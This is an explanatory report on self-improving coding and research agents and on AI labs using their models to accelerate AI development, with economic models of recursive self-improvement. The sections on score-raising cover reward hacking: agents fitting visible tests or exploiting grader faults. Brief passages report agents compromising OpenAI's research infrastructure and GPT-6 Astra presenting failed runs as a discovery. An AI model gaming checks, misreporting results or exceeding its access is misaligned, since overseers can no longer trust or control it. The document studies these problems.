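Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test and kept a whole population of agents, as evolution does. Their loop works like this:

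1. An archive starts with one simple agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files.
2. The procedure picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, then more if it does well.
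5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* describes a similar system from the same year, whose score rose from 17 to 53 per cent on another sample.

The useful edits were ordinary engineering changes. Later agents could view and replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. The final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but fell short of the best closed-source ones. The run took about two weeks.

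The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed, so all of the gain came from using it better. The agents also couldn't change the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the first agent made every edit, however good its offspring became. Scores rose early but soon levelled off. The other control had no archive and always edited the latest working version, so one bad edit made later progress harder. In the full system, two of the eventual best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and the archive made it possible to recover from these drops.

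They also tested the evolved agents with other models and on another benchmark, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages:

| Test | First agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
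| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, so not all of its improvement was specific to SWE-bench. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, which could be due to chance.

#### Better at coding, or better at improving?

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an announcement by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, says that higher coding scores mean the agent "has also gotten better at improving itself". The reasoning is that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at editing agents. The first control supports this, because progress continued for longer when improved agents did the editing.

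An agent that is good at fixing bugs may still be poor at finding its own faults. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's coding score often doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement. Their system evaluates an agent by how well its descendants, the modified versions that come from it, perform.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, human-written procedure to turn the test logs into instructions for the next edit. Jenny Zhang, who led that project, then worked with researchers at Meta and elsewhere on a version that can edit this procedure too. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can edit the whole program, including the meta agent itself.

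This should matter most outside programming. In the paper's example, an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at editing code. The researchers ran the system on two tasks outside programming together, predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and designing the reward that trains a simulated robot. Its accuracy at predicting acceptance on unseen test cases rose from 0 to 71 per cent, and its robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the original meta agent made every edit, accuracy stayed at 0 and the robot score reached only 0.213.

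The first agent scored zero on the papers because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to these tasks by hand reached 59 per cent and 0.348, and the differences from the self-editing system were not statistically significant.

#### A direct test of the improver

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then measured the ability to improve by itself. They froze a meta agent, had it produce up to 50 new task agents for an unfamiliar job, and compared the best of these with the agent it started from:

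$$\text{imp@50} = s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{start}}$$

Here $s$ is the score on test tasks that the agents never saw during the search. The unfamiliar job was marking solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and the score was the share of marks that agreed with human experts. These are the median gains over five runs:

| What came from the earlier runs | imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 |
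| The meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |
| Both, from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a self-editing agent became better at making improvements. Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which had never worked on mathematics. During the earlier runs, it had built a tool to track scores and a memory to record what it learned. In one entry, it noted that version 55 predicted acceptances most accurately but was too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

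The starting point was again very low. The first task agent scored zero at marking because of the same format problem, and the original meta agent was deliberately simple. In most of its runs, it failed to raise the score above zero in 50 attempts. The result therefore shows that experience turned a very poor improver into a competent one, but it is little evidence of whether a competent improver can make itself excellent.

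A longer test gave less encouraging results. With 200 rounds and full freedom to edit themselves, agents with the experienced meta agent reached 0.64, and agents starting from scratch reached 0.61. Experience gave the agents an early lead, but the final difference was not significant.

### AIDE²

The company Weco AI announced a self-improving system called AIDE² on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), and published a full paper in September. AIDE² rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target or improving another agent's scaffold. These tasks are closer than bug fixing to the work that might speed up AI progress.

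*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of tasks with a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the results and rewrites the first agent's code. A rewrite counts as an improvement only if it raises the average score on private data that the inner agent never sees. Because the budget is fixed, a new version can't score higher simply by spending more.

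In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The starting agent was a stripped-down version of an older Weco product, which left some easy improvements to find.

One of the most useful changes was to the agent's memory. The first agent put its whole history into every prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final version wrote short summaries instead, and its prompts were about 50 times smaller on some benchmarks. It also pursued several approaches at once, while the first agent had always worked on the best solution so far.

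Srikanth and colleagues tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks, and it matched or beat the human-built agent on all of them. One benchmark involved improving a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem that wasn't in the search. This is good evidence that AIDE² did more than fit the agent to its own test. But the agent accepted at step 47 did better than the final agent on two of the four benchmarks, including the weather one, so a higher grade during the run didn't always mean a better agent elsewhere.

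#### The ignition test

Weco's engineers built the outer agent used in the main run, and it never changed. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the improver would also have to change.

Weco checked this separately with an "ignition test". The company put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Each had three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The self-improved agent averaged a final grade of 0.780, and the human-built one averaged 0.782.

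The self-improved agent neared its final grade after about 20 steps, and the other agent after about 40. Each agent had three runs, so Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive, and they say more runs would cost too much. AIDE² therefore produced an agent that is better at research, but there is no good evidence that this agent is also better at improving agents. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) similarly judge in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

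### How far the gains reach

Each of these projects chose its own tests, whereas *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of self-improving agent on the same tests. ACE edits a written playbook, AHE edits prompts, tools and other scaffold code, and the third is a hyperagent. Each agent practised on one of six text-based games, changing its scaffold after every attempt while the underlying model stayed fixed. The benchmark then tested the agents on tasks increasingly different from those they had practised.

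Three methods and six games give 18 combinations, except at the last level, where the benchmark reports eight pairings of games for the hyperagent alone:

| Level | What the agent faced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | A problem it had already practised on | Score fell in 8 of 18 |
| G1 | New problems of the same difficulty | Score rose in 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder problems in the same game | Score rose in 14 of 18 |
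| G3 | A different game needing the same main ability | Score rose in 9 of 18, fell in 7 |
| G4 | A game needing a different main ability | Score rose in 5 of 8 |

The gains were less reliable when the game changed, and they depended on which game was used for practice. All three methods got better at a game called Sweepmine after practising on another game, Hero, but got slightly worse at Hero after practising on Sweepmine.

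G0 compares two versions of the agent from partway through the practice, with less editing between them than between the first and last agents used at the other levels. This may help explain why the G0 result is poor even though old problems ought to be easiest. The result still shows that later edits can undo earlier gains.

The benchmark reports each gain as a share of the room for improvement:

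$$\text{HCI} = \frac{s_a - s_b}{s_r - s_b}$$

Here $s_b$ is the score before, $s_a$ the score after, and $s_r$ a reference score. An agent that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 with a reference of 1.0 has closed half the gap, so its HCI is 50 per cent. The measure becomes erratic when an agent starts near the reference. For example, when AHE's score in one game fell from 0.903 to 0.728, its HCI was −179 per cent. The counts in the table are therefore more reliable than averages of this index would be.

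#### What the agents chose to change

*SelfImprove-Bench* also classified the 915 changes that were still in place at the end. About 88 per cent changed prompts or stored notes, and 12 per cent changed other parts of the scaffold. None changed the improver, although the hyperagent had permission to edit it.

In a follow-up on one game, the researchers explicitly invited agents to change the improver, and 20 to 45 per cent of the surviving changes did. With a DeepSeek model, the score rose from 0.751 to 1.326 when the improver was editable and to 1.207 when it was frozen, so ordinary edits by an unchanged improver achieved about four-fifths of the gain. With Claude Opus 5.5 and an editable improver, the score was only 0.941, so the choice of model mattered more than whether the improver could change.

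Human-built agents remain competitive. Xu, Yang and colleagues compared the self-edited agents with three general-purpose coding agents on the six games. The self-edited agents scored highest in five, and Anthropic's Claude Code scored highest in the sixth without any practice on it.

### Luck that looks like improvement

Picking the highest score from many attempts favours lucky ones. Suppose 80 identical agents each attempt 60 tasks, with a 20 per cent chance of solving each task. Their average score will be about 12, but the best of the 80 will typically solve about 20, or 33 per cent. A system that kept only the top score would appear to have improved by 13 percentage points, even though the agents were no more capable than before.

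Luck can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise to 50 per cent, particularly since Zhang, Hu and colleagues retested the strongest candidates on 140 further tasks. Luck is a bigger problem when gains are small. Srikanth and colleagues warn that if AIDE² accepts a rewrite that scored well by luck, every later rewrite builds on the mistake.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much models appear to improve when they have not. They studied models that train on their own answers, which changes the weights rather than the scaffold, but the measurement problem is similar. They gave an untrained model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, and it seemed to learn 6 and forget 9.

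Most of this variation came from the way servers process requests. A model set to give its most likely answer can still answer differently when the server handles many requests together. When the researchers sent the problems one at a time, the number of changed results fell from 16 to 4.

Larger samples didn't prevent false gains. Researchers often count a problem as newly learned if the original model failed it in all 128 tries and the trained model solves it at least once in 128. By that rule, the original model appeared to learn 7 of 25 competition problems between two tests without any training. Requiring two successes seemed to fix this, but the false gains came back when Xu, Yan and colleagues checked more pairs of tests. They settled on pooling many tests of the untrained model and comparing each problem's later results with that pool.

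With this correction, three forms of self-training improved the model's results on at most 2 of 22 very hard problems. Training on answers from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of them. Self-training also made the model fail dozens of problems it used to solve, far more than chance would produce. A rising average could have hidden both findings. The study covers one small model, so it can't show that self-training fails in general.

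A scaffold can also collect useless parts. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) describes agents that added protection against failures that had never happened. The extra code did nothing, so it was accepted under a rule that allowed any change that didn't lower the score. By the fourth round, it was in 11 of 60 scaffolds. Under a rule that required a higher score, 2 scaffolds still had it because it sometimes arrived together with a real fix. AIDE² has at least one such part, a rule in its final agent meant to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the outside tests, they found that the rule had never changed a choice.

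### Raising the score without the ability

A loop that selects programs by score keeps whatever scores well, so an agent may fit its program to the examples it can see, speed up only the part that the test times, or exploit a fault in the marking. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it doesn't require any intention to cheat.

Reward hacking is common when agents try to improve code. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compared the scores that agents could see with their results on held-out tests. It found reward hacking in 73.8 per cent of attempts to speed up code for graphics chips and in 46.8 per cent of attempts to improve algorithms.

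AIDE² offers a more hopeful result. Srikanth and colleagues had its agents write faster code for graphics chips, then checked whether the code also sped up the training of real models. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 per cent for the first agent to 32 per cent for the last, even though the loop did not select for this directly. Scoring on private data probably helped, since tricks that work only on visible tests don't raise that score. The human-built agent's rate was 39 per cent, but the test had only 38 cases, so the difference between that agent and the final one is about three cases.

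Even a legitimate fix can raise an agent's score without making it better at research. One of the grading programs in AIDE²'s own tests crashed whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch for it. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the fault when it might have exploited it, but the repair could still have raised its score.

### Why self-play is harder to fool

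AlphaZero's training loop had little room for this kind of error. The program's goal was to win at chess, its score recorded whether it had won, and it couldn't alter the rules. People want a coding agent that is good at programming in general, but a benchmark is only a proxy for that, and an agent can score well on it without having the general skill.

Self-play also supplies a test that gets harder, because the opponent improves along with the player. An agent that edits itself against a fixed benchmark eventually stalls, once it has learned everything the benchmark can distinguish. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge and collaborators, explains this limit and presents a method for getting past it, in which the evaluators change along with the agents. This brings back some of the advantage of self-play, but without the fixed rules of a game, a higher score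 might only mean that the evaluator has become more lenient.

A self-editing agent may be able to change its own procedure for making improvements, which AlphaZero cannot do, but checking whether that procedure has got better is slow. A chess program gets a result from every game, whereas each result in Weco's ignition test took a complete run of 50 rewrites, and the company had six results.

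## AI companies using general models to build the next ones

Weco's agents could edit only the code around a model with fixed weights. Companies that train models can also change the weights, the data and the tests, and since 2025 they have given a growing share of that work to their existing models. People still choose what to work on and which results to trust.

### Who does what

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses Epoch AI's division of AI development into six kinds of work: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running them, analysing the results, and communicating. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents for all six. Code had the largest share in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs then grew notably. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what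 the agents wrote.

An incident at Anthropic shows how an engineer and Claude can divide the work. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally have taken a person two or three days.

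Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

In mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These figures measure only how long agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds more to them than one that fixes it in ten minutes.

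### A product that can do its makers' work

Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that program, and they also need a great deal of programming to make the next model. A model that gets better at programming for customers also gets better at the company's own programming. Chess engines and protein models do not have this property. AlphaZero's skill at chess, for example, was of no use to the engineers who built it.

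A model can help build its successor if it has some of the skills that AI development requires. Even a model that could only write code could do part of the work. But AI development also includes reading papers, diagnosing hardware faults and explaining results to colleagues, so a broader model can take over more of the steps.

A general model isn't equally good at every part of AI development. OpenAI estimated that, from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

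### AlphaEvolve and the one per cent

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in May 2025, is a small enough example to follow from start to finish. It combines Gemini, a general model, with automatic tests:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that gives any version a score.
2. The system puts some earlier versions and their scores into a prompt, and Gemini proposes edits.
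3. The system runs the test on each edited program, stores the promising ones and repeats the process.

One of the programs was part of the software that trains Gemini. Training involves multiplying large grids of numbers, which a chip has to do in blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the grids. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the block size. DeepMind's engineers used half of the grid shapes from real workloads for the search and kept the other half to check the result. The multiplication ran 23 per cent faster on average with the new rule than with the engineers' own, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

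Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, relates the two percentages. If a part of a job takes up a share $p$ of the total time, and someone makes that part $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

With $s$ at 1.23 and a total saving of 1 per cent, $p$ is about 5 per cent, so training would have taken only about 5 per cent less time even if AlphaEvolve had made the operation instantaneous.

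A 1 per cent saving is worth having on a very expensive training run, but it is weak as self-improvement. Google could use the saving to do 1 per cent more training, but the resulting Gemini would hardly be better at finding the next saving. Fifty separate cuts of 1 per cent would shorten training by about 39 per cent, but each one requires a part of the process that can still be made more efficient and a test that can detect the improvement.

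### What Anthropic has measured

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. These figures depend on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. But every model starts from the same code, so their results can be compared.

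In a more ambitious test, agents worked on the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success was measured as the share recovered of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

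The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in their colleagues' work with Claude where the person had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed models only what came before the detour and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the person had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

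This comparison favoured the models, because the researchers had picked moments where a person went wrong. At another 127 moments, where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. The test shows that the models' judgement is improving but was still well short of that of a researcher who is working well.

Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a longer program is not necessarily more useful.

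In September Anthropic published a broader index, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers, among other things, how much of the research and development AI performs. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

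By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. The rise is too large to dismiss, but the exact figure depends on Claude's assessment of its own contribution.

### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

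OpenAI looks at the tasks its researchers hand to agents and estimates how long each would take a person. These are the shares that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These come closer to real research than a benchmark does, but the researchers decide what to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed. A different mix of tasks could change the success rate a lot even if the agent's ability stayed the same. For example, an agent that succeeds at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of serving-code tasks would succeed 43 per cent of the time if a third of its tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, and 61 per cent of the time if two-thirds were monitoring. Changes in delegation can also make an agent's improvement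 look smaller, because researchers who come to trust it may give it harder work.

The condition "without anyone stepping in" matters. In the September report, which used an earlier version of the method, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

That report also announced that OpenAI had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is to build an automated researcher by March 2028. In OpenAI's November interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with all the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had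 helped produce key insights into pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How much faster is the whole process?

If its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, a company could write code eight times as fast and still take just as long to produce a better model. The simplest way to estimate AI's overall effect on research is to ask the staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.

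Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had criticised the use of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Developers often overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

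A small METR team later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark results, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team's main measure was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that included unreleased models. On this index, Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

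METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it, enough on its own to make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

The 1.9 estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the benchmarks also have clear right answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers.

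Whether AI progress appears to be speeding up depends partly on whether one counts unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

#### From faster researchers to faster progress

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

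The argument starts from the fact that models improve through better methods and through more training compute. Suppose that each normally supplies half of the progress. If compute grows as before, total progress can double only if progress in methods triples, from 0.5 to 1.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better methods in turn need both researchers' labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $C$. If the two matter equally, then

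$$\text{progress in methods} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With $C$ unchanged, going two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Researchers working at this pace also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the labour estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times from the internal models.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation's assumptions are loose enough to produce quite different answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough to double overall progress. It disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling would take an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times what the company had observed. A reported speed-up of twelve times could therefore mean that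 progress has much more than doubled or that it has barely changed. METR's benchmark comparison is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this conversion.

#### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents, so they benefit commercially from evidence that these agents have transformed their own research. Cotra notes that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

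The companies also have reasons to understate, since their safety policies attach significance to such thresholds and a company may prefer to find that it hasn't reached one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

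Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown on the same weekend that the company published its September figures. This doesn't settle whether the figures are right, because a warning about a powerful product is still a claim that the product is powerful.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, which does not sell models, tested general models on its own staff's work. The tasks included planning research projects, running pilot experiments, analysing data and designing graphics. For each task, staff listed the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

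Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's own benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The models did badly on the research tasks. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is worrying if models are to judge each other's research.

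In an earlier round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but let them write too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A human researcher might easily have chosen the wrong setting too, but mistaking the failures for a discovery is worse, because the next experiment would build on it.

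The models may have met the easier criteria, so a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that they are 65 per cent of the way to replacing anyone. But staff do eventually hand tasks over to models. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step.

Epoch's results are compatible with OpenAI's 46 per cent. OpenAI's researchers pick jobs they think an agent can do, whereas Epoch's staff tested the models on jobs they regularly do themselves and held the output to the standard for finished work. An agent's output can save a researcher hours and still need corrections that only the researcher would know to make.

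### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models are becoming central to AI development and that progress in 2026 will be rapid. But in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. He says runaway improvement needs a closed loop that makes bigger gains each time round and loses no efficiency, and he expects friction to break all three conditions.

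Part of the friction is that agents are best at improving one number at a time, such as a model's error on a test set. A leading model has to be good at thousands of things, and a change that helps with one can make it worse at another. Lambert thinks the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together. He remembers the excitement about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of neural networks, but AutoML never changed his job.

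Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone can think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model tend to suggest similar ideas. Finally, people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, however good the models become.

Several of the findings above support Lambert's view. The agents' 97 per cent result didn't carry over cleanly to large models, and Epoch's models did worst on open-ended work. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown, which is another example of Amdahl's law. OpenAI had a similar experience in mathematics. The day after it released its large batch of results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

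The agents have also caused delays. In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

There is little evidence on how the number of agents affects how much researchers get done. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers now average a daily peak of at least four agents running at once, which is about the number at which Lambert expects the large gains. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI's figures don't show whether the heavy users get close to ten times as much done.

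Anthropic's main reply is that progress in AI rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Mostly, people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is now good at that. Even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, each person can steer far more work than before. The company describes three possible futures:

- The trend stalls, because judgement can't be trained by adding compute and data, or because chips and electricity run short.
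- AI does most of the development and efficiency gains compound, while people still set directions and judge results.
- AI systems design and build their own successors, and computing power sets the pace.

Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for the second of these, and considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept rising along the same kind of curve. This is a weak answer to Lambert, who writes that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential", because the early part of a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, gives little sign of where it will flatten.

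METR's finding is a more serious problem for Lambert, because a doubled rate of progress is hard to reconcile with the idea that friction cancels most of the gains. It doesn't refute him, since the rate could double once and then hold steady, which would still be linear progress. But even that would take more help from AI than his argument suggests, because, on Cotra's account, sustaining the faster pace requires ever more of it as the easy improvements run out.

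METR also reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outside readers can't compare it with Lambert's list.

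## How the contrast changes forecasts of capability growth

Whether AI companies' gains compound or slow down depends largely on how much a better model speeds up work on the next one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) express this as a condition that anyone with the right company data could check. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, which means AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power, and they avoid the disputed term "recursive self-improvement".

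### Two feedback loops

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, written $A$. The less computing power it takes to train an AI system to a given level, the higher $A$ is. By one measure, $A$ rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Its rate of improvement, $\dot{A}$, depends partly on how many people are working on it and partly on $A$ itself. Better algorithms give researchers better tools, but they also leave fewer easy improvements to find.

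An elasticity measures the net effect as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. If the elasticity of $\dot{A}$ with respect to $A$ is 0.4, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the pace of improvement by 0.4 per cent. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers.

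AI adds a second loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two elasticities. For example, suppose that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capabilities, $C$, by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in capabilities raises the pace of improvement by 0.8 per cent. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Acceleration sustains itself when the two loops together exceed 1:

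$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

In the example, the total is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which isn't enough. If models became more useful in research, so that the 0.8 per cent became 1.4, the total would be 1.1.

Suppose efficiency is growing by 50 per cent a year and nobody adds researchers or chips. If the total is 0.8, growth will have slowed to about 20 per cent a year by the time efficiency is 100 times as high. If the total is exactly 1, growth will still be 50 per cent at that point, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the total is 1.2, growth will have reached about 126 per cent and will still be rising.

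Progress can be very fast even with a total below 1, as long as companies keep adding people and hardware. Full automation doesn't guarantee the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted, because even a fully automated laboratory slows down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

Better models earn more revenue, which buys more computing power, creating a further feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy with fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors, and finds that growth becomes infinite within six years. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their estimate, mainly for simplicity and because they expect large economic effects to take longer.

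### The 15 per cent threshold

To put numbers on the condition, they combine people, experiments and AI labour into a single quantity, research effort $R$. The condition then becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

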